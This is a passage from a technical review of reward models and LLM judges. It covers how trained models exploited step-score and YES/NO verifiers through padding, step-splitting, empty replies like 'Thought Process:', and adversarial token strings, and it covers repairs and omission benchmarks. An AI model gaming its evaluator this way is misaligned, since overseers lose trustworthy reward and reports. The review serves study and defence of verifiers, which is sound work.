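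Together they raised accuracy to 31.4 percent, slightly above the correctness reward alone. But if nobody checks the final answer, an empty answer would get zero under Clip, the best possible result.

Judges can also learn to pad their output during training. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to write critiques and received a reward when they resembled human ones. When the reward measured how many of the human points the model had covered, the model produced far too many critiques. A measure that also penalised irrelevant points worked for longer, but eventually the model began repeating identical critiques. Its reward for matching the human critiques rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell.

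Rewarding correct beginnings produced a subtler kind of padding. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave wrong answers credit for the part before the first mistake. Of the 3,000 wrong answers it examined, 88 percent had at least one correct step. A correct answer earned 1, and the correct opening of a wrong answer earned 0.5. The model learned to cut its reasoning into smaller steps. If a long step ended in an error, splitting it put most of its text before the error, where it counted as correct.

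To counter this, Liu and colleagues stopped rewarding the last part of the correct opening, equal in tokens to the length of the question. The number of steps dropped substantially, and average accuracy on three models was 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than with the correctness reward alone. The change should also discourage empty answers, although the paper doesn't present it that way. "Thank you." is shorter than almost any mathematics question, so none of it would be rewarded.

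Stopping halfway wouldn't raise a model's score under this scheme either. A half-finished answer scores at most 0.5, while a full attempt with the same correct opening scores 0.5 if it fails and 1 if it succeeds.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that combine text and diagrams. The researchers tried two ways of adding step scores to a correctness reward, either as an average over the whole answer or as a separate reward for each step. In both cases the model's answers became shorter, with fewer steps, and it was less accurate than a model trained on correctness alone.

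The paper attributes the problem to the judge's training labels. Once a solution has gone wrong, its later steps rarely lead to the right answer, so labels for late steps are often negative, and the judge learned to give lower scores towards the end of a solution. If the early steps score 0.9 and the late ones 0.7, a model can raise its average by leaving out the late ones. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't relabel the data to test it. To prevent the problem, they stopped using the scores as reward amounts. A correct answer earned 1, or 0.5 if the judge's score dropped by 30 percent or more from one step to the next, and a wrong answer earned nothing. An empty answer earns nothing under this rule, whatever the judge's scores. A model trained this way improved about twice as much on six tests as one trained on correctness alone.

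Averaging also performed poorly in tests by Liu and colleagues, where a mixture of the average step score and correctness did 1.4 to 3.1 points worse than correctness alone on each of their three models.

The direction of most of these failures follows from when an extra step raises the judge's part of the reward.

| Reward from the judge | When an extra step pays | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
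| Sum of scores | when its score is above zero | filler (Gao and colleagues), plans without solutions (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Average score | when its score is above the average so far | shorter answers (*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model*) |
| Minimum score | never | empty answers (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Fixed reward for the correct opening | when it moves text in front of the first error | smaller steps (Liu and colleagues) |

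### Tying step scores to the outcome

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, tried to fix the judge instead of the rule for combining its scores. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, has the judge estimate h(t), the probability that step t contains the first error given that all the earlier steps were sound. The probability that the solution is still sound after step t is then

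S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)),

and step t earns a reward of log(1 − h(t)). Adding up the rewards over an answer with T steps gives log S(T).

Zhang and colleagues tie S(T) to the outcome when they train the judge. Training raises S(T) for solutions with a correct final answer. For the others, it lowers S(T) and also teaches the judge which step went wrong first. An ordinary process reward model learns each step's label separately, so its scores need not combine into a sensible judgment of the whole answer. The outcome alone isn't enough, because when the researchers left out the training on locating the first error, the judge's accuracy in choosing among 128 candidate solutions to MATH problems fell from 56.6 to 38.2 percent.

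They then used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter math model without checking any final answers. Training stayed stable, and the model scored 77.8 percent on a 500-problem subset of MATH. In their own tests, PURE reached 76.0 percent without checked answers, and a run that used only checked answers reached 76.2.

On paper, this reward should still favour stopping. It is the product rule written in logarithms, so no extra step can raise the total.

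Zhang and colleagues justify the reward with a theorem by Ng and colleagues, but without checked answers there is no other reward for the theorem to preserve. Grześ showed that the potential of the finished answer must be zero, but Zhang and colleagues keep it, and it is the only thing the model is trained to increase.

So the stability needs another explanation, which their additional runs partly provide. They tried the logarithm with ordinary judges, and their own judge with the plain score 1 − h instead of the logarithm.

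| | Plain step scores | Logarithms of step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judges | long, repetitive answers | answer length collapses |
| Conditional judge | answer length collapses | stable |

The top row fits the arithmetic, since adding positive numbers encourages padding and adding negative ones encourages stopping. In the bottom row, the conditional judge's plain scores are also positive and should produce padding, but the answers got shorter. Using logarithms should have encouraged stopping, but it didn't. Zhang and colleagues take the results as evidence that their formula is necessary, but they don't explain why the answers got shorter with plain scores.

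Training on outcomes may have taught the judge to give low scores to text that doesn't look like part of a real solution. The judge wasn't tested on empty answers, so this is a guess. It still gets no signal that an answer is over. The run shows that a model can train on such a judge for a while without collapsing, but it doesn't show that the judge would give "Thank you." a low score.

### Small models and several changes at once

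All the mathematics runs used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might find the empty answer sooner or never produce it at all, and we can't tell which from these runs. Training curves also vary from run to run. Zhang and colleagues averaged their search results over three random seeds but gave single figures for reinforcement learning.

The cleanest comparison is the one between the sum and the minimum in PURE, because the judge and the problems stayed the same and the gap was enormous. Cheng and colleagues' comparison between judge-only and mixed rewards is less clean, because they trained the judge-only runs at half the learning rate, so two things changed at once. Slower learning would normally delay a collapse, so this difference probably makes mixed rewards look less effective than they are. Conditional Reward Modeling differs from PURE in even more ways, including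 the judge's training labels, the reward formula and the set of problems, so comparing their scores directly gives little evidence of which change mattered.

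## Tests that give verifiers cut, empty or opening-only answers

In a controlled test, researchers remove part or all of an answer and see how the judge scores what is left. This makes it easier to tell what went wrong than in a training run, where the model, the judge and the reward formula all affect one another.

### Solutions with half the steps missing

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, ran such a test on discriminative verifiers, the judges that compute a score directly. They sampled 32 solutions to each question in several sets of mathematics problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork process reward model scored each solution whole, then again with one part removed: the question, the first half of the steps, the last half of the steps, or everything except the final answer.

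Removing the question changed the scores least. Removing the last half of the steps often changed them more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most. Xu and colleagues conclude that the judge depends heavily on complete reasoning.

Xu and colleagues measured the absolute change |r − r*|, where r is the score of the whole solution and r* the score of the cut one. A fall from 0.9 to 0.3 and a rise from 0.3 to 0.9 both count as 0.6. They don't report whether the scores fell, so the results don't show that the judge penalises incomplete answers.

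Even a judge that takes no account of truncation would produce large absolute changes. Skywork's scores are forecasts of success. Suppose that solutions score 0.6 at the halfway point, and that the second half settles the matter, so that 60 percent of them end with a score of 1 and 40 percent with 0. Cutting the second half lowers the score of each successful solution by 0.4 and raises the score of each failed one by 0.6. The average absolute change is

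0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48,

while the average change with its sign is zero. The large changes may therefore mean only that the second half of a solution contains the result.

Xu and colleagues also had judges choose among 16 solutions to each problem, all written by one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. Each judge read the solutions with the same part missing from each, and the researchers checked whether the chosen solution had the right answer. Without selection, the model averaged 64.4 percent correct on four test sets.

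| What the judge read | 1.5B judge | 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| No question | 66.1 | 67.2 |
| No first half | 65.5 | 66.4 |
| No last half | 64.6 | 64.5 |

Selection barely helped without the last half, except with a weaker model of 1 billion parameters, which averaged 24.8 percent without selection. When an outcome reward model chose among eight of its solutions, the average rose to 35.2 percent with the full input, 32.6 percent without the last half and 32.2 percent without the question. A weak model probably makes more of its mistakes in the first half, where a judge can still find them.

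Every candidate had the same part removed, so the judge never had to choose between a half-finished solution and a complete one. The experiment measures how well a judge can predict success from half a solution. Testing whether a judge would pick an unfinished solution over a finished one would require putting both in the same pool.

### Step judges that reward an opening sentence

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, altered solutions in eight ways and recorded whether the scores rose or fell. They tested two 7-billion-parameter process reward models, one from the Skywork family and one called Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Rewording a solution, reordering it within a step, or making it wordier or terser changed the average score by 0.04 or less. Three other changes had larger effects on at least one judge:

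| Change | Qwen judge, average change | Skywork judge, average change |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the reasoning | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The eighth change paired each solution with the wrong question. The paper's text contradicts its table about which judge noticed this more, so the result is hard to use. None of the eight changes cut a solution short or emptied it.

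Such an answer appeared anyway when Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with a judge's score as the only reward. With the Qwen judge, the model came to give the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps, and accuracy fell to zero.

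With a Skywork judge, the model learned to write long, elaborate and mostly wrong solutions. The reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4 percent. Much of the gain came from style. On new problems, the trained model's solutions scored 0.641 on average, up from 0.246 before training. Rewording the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered the average to 0.472, removing 43 percent of the gain.

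The two outcomes fit the two meanings of a step score. The Qwen judge checks for the first error, and Tiwari and colleagues used its lowest step score. A small model makes a mistake in almost every attempt at an AIME problem, but an opening sentence contains none, so it should score higher than a full attempt. The Skywork judge predicts success, and they used its score for the last step. An opening sentence should then score about as low as the model's chance of solving the problem, so to score well, the model had to write something that looked likely to succeed. The judges also differ in size and training, so this explanation is unproven.

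A judge's resistance to one kind of attack does not reliably predict its resistance to another. Tiwari and colleagues also searched for strings of tokens that would raise the scores of wrong solutions. One string of 100 tokens raised the small Skywork judge's average on eight new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. Such strings were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore". The same search failed against the Qwen judge, whose average fell slightly from 0.287 to 0.245, even though that judge gave full marks to a bare opening sentence.

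Omissions in the middle of a solution need a different test. *PRMBench* (2025) tests process reward models on redundant steps, various kinds of errors, and sensitivity. The sensitivity part covers the critical conditions and implicit requirements that a solution needs to be logically complete. A judge that reads prefixes can in principle detect a missing condition, because a later step depends on it. If a solution divides by x − 3 without ruling out x = 3, the fault is visible at the division. A truncated solution has no later step where the gap could show.

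### Ten replies with no content

Generative verifiers often fail to recognise empty replies, even though they usually read the whole answer before judging it. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when a training run collapsed, and reported it in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. Cheng and colleagues hoped that such verifiers would recognise empty replies.

The run trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 30,000 questions. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a reference answer and wrote YES or NO, for a reward of 1 or 0. The answers suddenly shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the model 5,000 new questions. It replied with only "Thought Process:" to 94 percent of them, and most of the other replies were variations on "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these replies correct.

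Zhao and colleagues then tested twelve judges with ten fixed replies. Four contained no words: a single blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. The others were "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", "Solution", and the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five benchmarks:

- Multi-subject RLVR, with 6,000 questions from many subjects
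- NaturalReasoning, with 5,000 open-ended questions
- GSM8K, with 1,319 grade-school word problems
- MATH, with 5,000 competition problems
- AIME, with 933 problems from 1983 to 2024

None of the replies answers any of these questions, so every YES is a false acceptance.

The general-purpose judges had enough information to reject the replies. Their prompt put the question, the reply and the reference answer under separate headings, which showed where the reply ended. The instructions asked for NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous". Neither the causal mask nor a missing end marker can explain a YES here, because the judges failed to act on missing content even though the prompt showed that the reply was over.

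The table shows false acceptance rates, in percent. The first two columns are averages over the ten replies, and the last is the highest rate for any one reply on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Multi-subject RLVR | All five benchmarks | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 66.2 | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 55.0 | 76.9 | 92.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4 | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 14.6 | 53.6 |
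| Omni-Judge | 19.6 | 14.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.0 | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier | 4.6 | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| o1 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |

The table leaves out the two repaired judges, which are described below. Omni-Judge, General-Verifier and Multi-sub RM are models trained specifically to check answers.

Testing on only one benchmark could have been badly misleading. On Multi-subject RLVR, Qwen2.5-72B accepted some of the openings about 70 percent of the time, while o1 and Claude 4 had acceptance rates below 4 percent for nearly every reply. On MATH, however, Claude 4 accepted a single blank space 57.7 percent of the time. On GSM8K, which had the easiest mathematics problems in the test, o1 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." for 37.3 percent of the questions.

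Replies other than the ten also fooled GPT-4o. Zhao and colleagues searched 1.5 million short texts for ones similar in meaning to the English openings and tried a few on the model. It accepted "Let's do this step by step." for half of the GSM8K questions. They also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who fooled smaller judges on mathematics problems with empty symbols, using GPT-4o as the standard of correctness.

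All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer models. The 2026 run by Tiwari and colleagues ended with nearly the same opening sentence, but it used a discriminative judge released in early 2025.

### Written reasoning, votes and the question

Zhao and colleagues next tried two common ways of making a judge more reliable. They asked it to reason in writing before its verdict and took the majority of five such verdicts. In a separate test, they removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the reply and the reference answer. The table shows the average percentage of false acceptances for two judges.

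| Benchmark | 72B, standard | 72B, reasoning and votes | 72B, no question | 7B, standard | 7B, reasoning and votes | 7B, no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |

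Reasoning and voting helped the larger judge on three benchmarks but made the smaller one worse on all five. They also had mixed effects on the LLaMA judges. LLaMA3-8B's false acceptance rate on MATH fell from 85.6 to 42.5 percent, while LLaMA3-70B's rate on GSM8K rose from 83.4 to 96.7 percent.

Zhao and colleagues changed both things at once, so the separate effects are unknown. If a judge's tries are independent, majority voting makes its occasional mistakes rarer and its habitual mistakes more common. With five tries, a judge that accepts an empty reply 20 percent of the time would accept it by majority about 6 percent of the time. A judge that accepts it 70 percent of the time would accept it by majority about 84 percent of the time.

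Larger judges weren't consistently better at rejecting empty replies either. Among seven Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest empty replies, but its verdicts on ordinary answers were close to random. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters accepted far more. Those with 7 and 14 billion accepted few and judged ordinary answers well, but the false acceptance rate rose again at 32 and 72 billion.

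Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves, then compare the reference answer with their own answer instead of the one they were asked to judge. The two match, so the judge writes YES. The researchers had occasionally seen Claude 4 do this.

Removing the question is a good test of this idea, because a judge can't solve a problem it hasn't read. Without the question, the large judge's false acceptances on the three mathematics benchmarks fell to between 0 and 2.8 percent. The effect of written reasoning on the small judge also fits this idea. Reasoning lets it work through easy problems, and its false acceptances on GSM8K rose from 12.8 to 87.6 percent. The rate barely changed on AIME, where most problems are too hard for it.

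But this can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA3-8B accepted 82 percent of the empty replies on AIME, although it can solve very few of those problems. Claude 4 accepted more on AIME (28.2 percent) than on GSM8K (4.7 percent), the reverse of what this explanation predicts. The large Qwen judge still accepted half of the replies on NaturalReasoning when it had no question to solve.

Zhao and colleagues recommend omitting the question when checking mathematics answers. They are more cautious about other subjects, where a judge often needs the question to decide whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing. The method also requires a reference answer.

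Xu and colleagues found that removing the question hardly affected their judges, but those judges had a real solution to read. When the reply is empty, the judge has only the question and the reference answer to read.

### Training a judge on first sentences

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues added unfinished answers to its training data. They started from an existing set of 160,000 answers labelled correct or incorrect. They picked 20,000 of its questions at random, had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. In a typical one, the model writes that solving the problem requires finding the mode, median and average of some donations. The researchers labelled all 20,000 sentences NO, added them to the original set, and trained two judges on the combined data. None of the ten test replies was among the new examples.

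The repaired judges, called Master-RM, accepted almost none of these answers. The version with 7 billion parameters accepted an average of 0.1 percent over the five benchmarks and 2.9 percent in the worst case. The 32-billion version accepted an average of 0.8 percent and 5.4 percent in the worst case.

The fairest comparison is with Multi-sub RM, which started from the same 7-billion model and learned from the original 160,000 answers alone.

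| Judge | False acceptances, average | Worst case | Agreement with people | Accuracy, VerifyBench | Accuracy, VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no further training | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 | 89.05 | 80.20 |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 | 95.00 | 82.50 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 | 94.45 | 84.40 |

The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. VerifyBench is a public test of judges that are given a reference answer.

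Ordinary training in checking answers, along with a different prompt, cut false acceptances from 12.6 to 1.1 percent before any truncated examples were added. The truncated examples, which were first sentences labelled NO, removed most of the remaining false acceptances. That matters in reinforcement learning because a model needs only one reply that fools the judge. The judge's verdicts on ordinary answers hardly changed, so the extra NO labels didn't make it reject everything.

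Zhao and colleagues took every truncated example from the start of a solution. A solution that breaks off halfway is harder to judge, although a judge with a reference answer should notice that there is no final answer to compare with it. A solution that leaves something out but still ends in the right answer would pass, because the judge is instructed to look only at the final answer.

They also didn't repeat the collapsed training run with a repaired judge. The ten test replies were fixed in advance, but a model in training keeps producing new replies and would learn to use any that the repair had missed.

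The same approach should work for process reward models, whose training labels normally assume that every prefix continues. But a judge that scores prefixes during search can't just learn that openings are wrong, because openings are normal inputs for it. It would need examples of the same opening both as an unfinished answer and as a final one, with an end marker only on the final version.

### Reading a solution backwards

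Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, change what the judge reads. They begin by restating, as a derivative, that an ordinary process reward model's score for a step ignores all later steps. If r_t is the score of step t in a solution with T steps, then

∂r_t / ∂s_{t+k} = 0 for every k from 1 to T − t.

Their judge, BiPRM, reads each solution twice. The first reading is in the usual order. For the second, the program reverses the steps, so the judge reads the question followed by s_T, s_{T−1} and so on down to s_1, and it scores step t from the steps that come after it in the solution. A small added network then combines the two scores:

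r_t = σ_t × (forward score) + (1 − σ_t) × (backward score).

The weight σ_t lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the judge's internal state in both readings. The whole solution's score is the lowest score among its steps.

Zhang and colleagues trained judges of three sizes, from 1 to 7 billion parameters, and had them choose among up to 128 solutions to each problem. Reading in both directions raised the average share of correct choices by 3.3 to 4.2 percentage points. On ProcessBench, which tests whether judges can find the first error, one 1.5-billion-parameter judge's average score rose from 24.6 to 30.2. Most of that gain came from a few large increases, such as one from 13.3 to 32.9 on a set of olympiad problems.

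The second reading doubles the computation, so the extra computation alone could explain part of the gain. To check this, Zhang and colleagues averaged the scores of two separately trained forward judges, which takes about as much computation. BiPRM still did better in all twelve comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.1 points. Because the two readings can run at the same time, scoring one solution took 29.4 milliseconds instead of 28.0.

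In one example, the task is to find a formula for a sequence that starts at 1, where each later term is twice the previous one plus 1. The solution lists the terms 1, 3, 7 and 15, guesses the formula 2n − 1, and then tries to prove it with a false calculation. The forward judge gave every step at least 0.99. The backward judge gave the guess 0.29 and the false calculation 0.00.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the later steps, but the forward judge could have rejected the guess without them. The solution had already listed the third term as 7, but the formula gives 5, and the forward judge missed this contradiction.

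A judge that reads backward can also miss errors, because it doesn't see the earlier steps. In another example, a solution correctly sets up πr²/(2πr) = 20 but then simplifies it to r²/r = 20, losing the 2. The later steps follow from the mistake, and the backward judge gave the faulty step 0.63. The forward judge gave it 0.01, and the combined score was 0.18.

Zhang and colleagues did not test BiPRM on empty or truncated answers. They also removed all one-step solutions from its training data, so a one-step reply such as "Thank you." would be unlike anything it learned from.

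Backward reading should still help with truncation, because the last step always comes directly after the question, where the judge can identify it. In the finished solutions used for training, that step contains the final answer. If the algebra solution stops at 5x = 6x − 14, the backward judge gets an unsolved equation there instead. It could learn to give that a low score without any end marker.

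Three things could limit this benefit:

- The weight σ_t rises towards the end of a solution, so the backward score counts least at the last step. With a weight of 0.8, a forward score of 0.97 and a backward score of 0.10 combine to about 0.80.
- A one-step reply is the same text in either order. Unless the prompt marks the reversed order, the second reading of "Thank you." adds no information.
- In beam search, the step directly after the question is only the latest one so far.

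*Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes another judge with a similar name, BiRM. It is called "bi-directional" but produces two scores from the same prefix, without reading backwards. One estimates how likely the steps so far are to be correct, and the other forecasts success. BiRM adds them, with a weight on the forecast.

Combining the two scores helps find errors. On PRMBench, a correctness judge detected more errors in early steps and a forecasting judge detected more in later ones, while BiRM, which combines both scores, did better than either judge throughout. The combination doesn't help detect truncation, because both scores use only the prefix.

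### Comparing the types of verifier

A generative verifier can also work step by step. In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a judge that writes an analysis of each step, writes and runs a short program to check it, and then gives its verdict. It can repeat the check several times and average the results. This is far more thorough than computing one number, but each check still covers only the steps up to that point.

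GenPRM's training labels also reward progress, in principle. A step counts as good if the chance of success after it is at least 0.8 times the chance before it. An empty step leaves the chance unchanged, so it passes. A stricter rule requiring the chance to rise would exclude empty steps, but the judge performed worse when the researchers tried it.

The table compares the types that produced results in these tests.

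| Verifier | What it reads before scoring | Where it failed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative, step by step | The question and the steps so far | Gave a bare opening sentence full marks in training (Tiwari and colleagues) | One reading of the solution |
| Generative, YES or NO only | The question, the whole reply and a reference answer | Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8 percent of empty replies | One reading and one word of output |
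| Generative, with reasoning and five votes | The same | Qwen2.5-72B accepted 50.9 percent, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 12.6 to 40.4 | Five written checks of each reply |
| Two-direction | The steps so far, and separately the steps that follow | The backward reading missed a lost factor of 2. No tests on incomplete answers | Twice the computation, about 5 percent more time |

The rows don't rank the verifier types, because no two types scored the same incomplete outputs. Xu and colleagues gave their half-solutions only to discriminative verifiers, which had no reference answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested its ten empty replies only on generative verifiers that had a reference answer. BiPRM received only complete solutions. The high rates for generative verifiers therefore don't show that discriminative ones are safer, especially since two training runs with discriminative judges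 also ended in empty replies.

None of these experiments scored the same truncated answer with and without an end marker either, so the missing end marker and the unfamiliar text both remain possible explanations for the discriminative verifiers' results.

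## Tests that remove facts from documents a judge reads in full

A judge that reads a complete document in one prompt can tell where it ends, so an end marker wouldn't help it notice an omission. Researchers test these judges by deleting known material from a finished document and giving them a second text that shows what should be there.

### Deleted lines in poems, numbers and code

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted. The models had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tasks cover three domains:

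- poems of 100 to 1,000 lines
- sequences of numbers, such as 117, 121, 125
- GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, shown as added and removed lines

In one of the pull requests, the deleted line is an entry in a list of character replacements. The code looks complete without it.

The score, called F1, reaches 100 percent only if a model lists every missing line and nothing else. A model that listed the whole original would find every missing line but score about 18 percent, because nine in ten of the lines it listed would not be missing.

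The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with written reasoning, averaged 71.2 percent. It scored 95.4 on number sequences and 87.3 on poems, but only 30.9 on pull requests, where no model exceeded 40.0. The pull requests were shorter than the poems on average, so length doesn't explain the low scores.

The models found insertions far more easily than deletions. When Fu and colleagues added lines from Harry Potter at the same rate as the deletions, three models scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86.2 percent on pull requests. With deletions, the same models scored 30.2 to 73.5 percent on poems and 29.0 to 35.7 percent on pull requests. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a line from Harry Potter stands out in a program even to a reader who never looks at the original.

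Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing. That is a problem for judging, where an answer may lack only one thing, but part of the effect may come from how the test is scored. Listing the whole original would score 67 percent when half the lines are missing, compared with 18 percent when fewer are.

### The gap hypothesis and the causal mask

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the operation a language model uses to draw on other positions in its text. Attention compares a query with the key, a kind of label, at each position and gives the most weight to the closest matches. A deleted line has no position in the copy, so it has no key to match.

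To test this, they put the placeholder `<missing line>` wherever they had deleted something. The table shows F1 scores in percent.

| Model | Poems | Poems, gaps marked | Pull requests | Pull requests, gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.5 | 87.4 | 35.7 | 64.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.2 | 50.4 | 31.3 | 46.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8 | 60.7 | 29.0 | 46.8 |

Over all three domains, the placeholder raised the models' average scores by 41.9 percent. A row of underlines helped less.

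The gains fit the hypothesis, but a placeholder would help whatever the cause of the failure, because it shows the model that a line is missing and where. The model then only has to copy the right line from the original. Attention may make comparing the two documents awkward, but not impossible, because the deleted line still has a key in the original. A model could search the copy for each original line and report those without a match. Fu and colleagues point out that a simple program can do this.

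The model answers after reading both documents, so the causal mask hides neither from it, but the mask might still make the comparison harder. The original comes first, so the model processes each of its lines without access to the copy. One result hints at such an effect. When Fu and colleagues moved the instructions from before the documents to after them, Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1 percent, and the other two models' scores fell too. With the instructions last, the mask prevents the model from using them while it processes the documents. But scores on pull requests hardly changed, and models may have been trained more on one prompt order. A proper test would compare similar models with and without the mask, which Fu and colleagues didn't do.

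### Newer models

These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier. In June 2026 the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still ranked the same 14 models.

In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave the deletion task to newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku. They were studying stray spaces inside words, which often appear in scanned documents. A moderate number of these spaces made both deleted and inserted lines harder to find, but the effect was stronger for deletions. GPT-5.2 did best in most settings, and written reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 but mostly didn't help Gemini.

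Newer models also have trouble recognizing that something is missing from a picture. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 452 images with an essential part missing. When asked directly about that part, the models correctly reported it as not visible in 50.6 percent of cases on average. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so in 70.1 percent of cases, and human annotators in 97.6 percent. The models' wrong answers more often described the part as clearly visible than as hard to see. Pictures differ from text, but this result makes it unlikely that the problem ended with the models of 2025.

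### Clinical notes with one fact removed

A judge rarely has an exact original to compare with an answer. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, the notes that AI scribes draft from recorded medical consultations. They cite three audits in which omissions made up 54 to 86 percent of all errors in such notes. The usual automated check is a judge that reads the transcript and the note.

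Fox works at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and the team designed the pipeline it recommends in the study. The team has released its note pairs, prompts and most of its judgements.

Notes written by clinicians couldn't serve as the answer key. All 98 that the team audited differed from their transcripts in ways that mattered, with an average of 7 to 11 such discrepancies per note. The team therefore built its own pairs of clean and flawed notes:

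1. A model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing any note, and three further model calls checked the list. On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, this step recovered 646 of 650 known facts.
2. A model corrected the clinician's note to match the list. The result is the clean note.
3. A model found every place where the clean note stated a chosen fact. About a third of the facts appeared more than once.
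4. The team deleted either every statement of the fact or only the main one, and repaired the grammar where necessary.
5. Two models from different families checked the result, and a third call settled any disagreement. After a complete removal, they checked that no trace of the fact survived, that no other fact had gone with it, and that the note still read naturally.

Only 71 of 126 complete removals passed, and the team discarded the rest. Most of the discarded documents still contained some trace of the fact or read as if something had been cut.

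The finished set has 500 pairs, including some from an earlier build. In 298, the flawed note lacks a fact, and in 202 it contains an added or altered statement. These are mistakes a scribe might make, so they are a fairer comparison than lines from Harry Potter. The main tests used 293 of the omissions and 112 clean notes.

### Two ways of scoring a judge

The first measure, paired discrimination, compares a judge's scores for the two notes in a pair:

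D = Pr(flawed note scores lower) + ½ × Pr(the scores are equal).

A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Computing the measure requires the clean version of the same note, which nobody has in deployment.

A deployed judge receives a single note and either flags it or doesn't. Its catch rate is the share of flawed notes it flags, and its over-rejection is the share of clean notes it flags. A judge that does well on pairs can still do badly on single notes. It might score every flawed note slightly below its clean version, but if scores vary much more between patients, no threshold will separate flawed notes from clean ones.

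Fox and colleagues combined three choices to make eight judge designs. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, answered with either yes or no or a score from 0 to 10, and was asked either once or eight times. All eight designs used the same GPT-family model with reasoning turned off. The last two columns are percentages.

| Task and answer | Times asked | D, added or altered | D, omissions | Omissions caught | Over-rejection |
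|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| Accuracy, yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6 | 7.4 |
| Accuracy, score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Accuracy, score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3 | 31.8 |
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3 | 32.1 |
| Accuracy and completeness, score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
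| Accuracy and completeness, score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Four of the eight designs did not tell the judge to look for omissions, so a result near 0.5 is expected from them. The other four did test whether a judge can find omissions when told to look, and they reached only 0.54 to 0.63. Two of those four caught over 40 percent of the omissions but also flagged about a third of the clean notes.

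The results for added and altered content also hold outside the team's data. On medical texts with errors labelled by physicians, the best of the eight designs scored 0.827. No comparable outside test exists for the omission results.

### Five remedies

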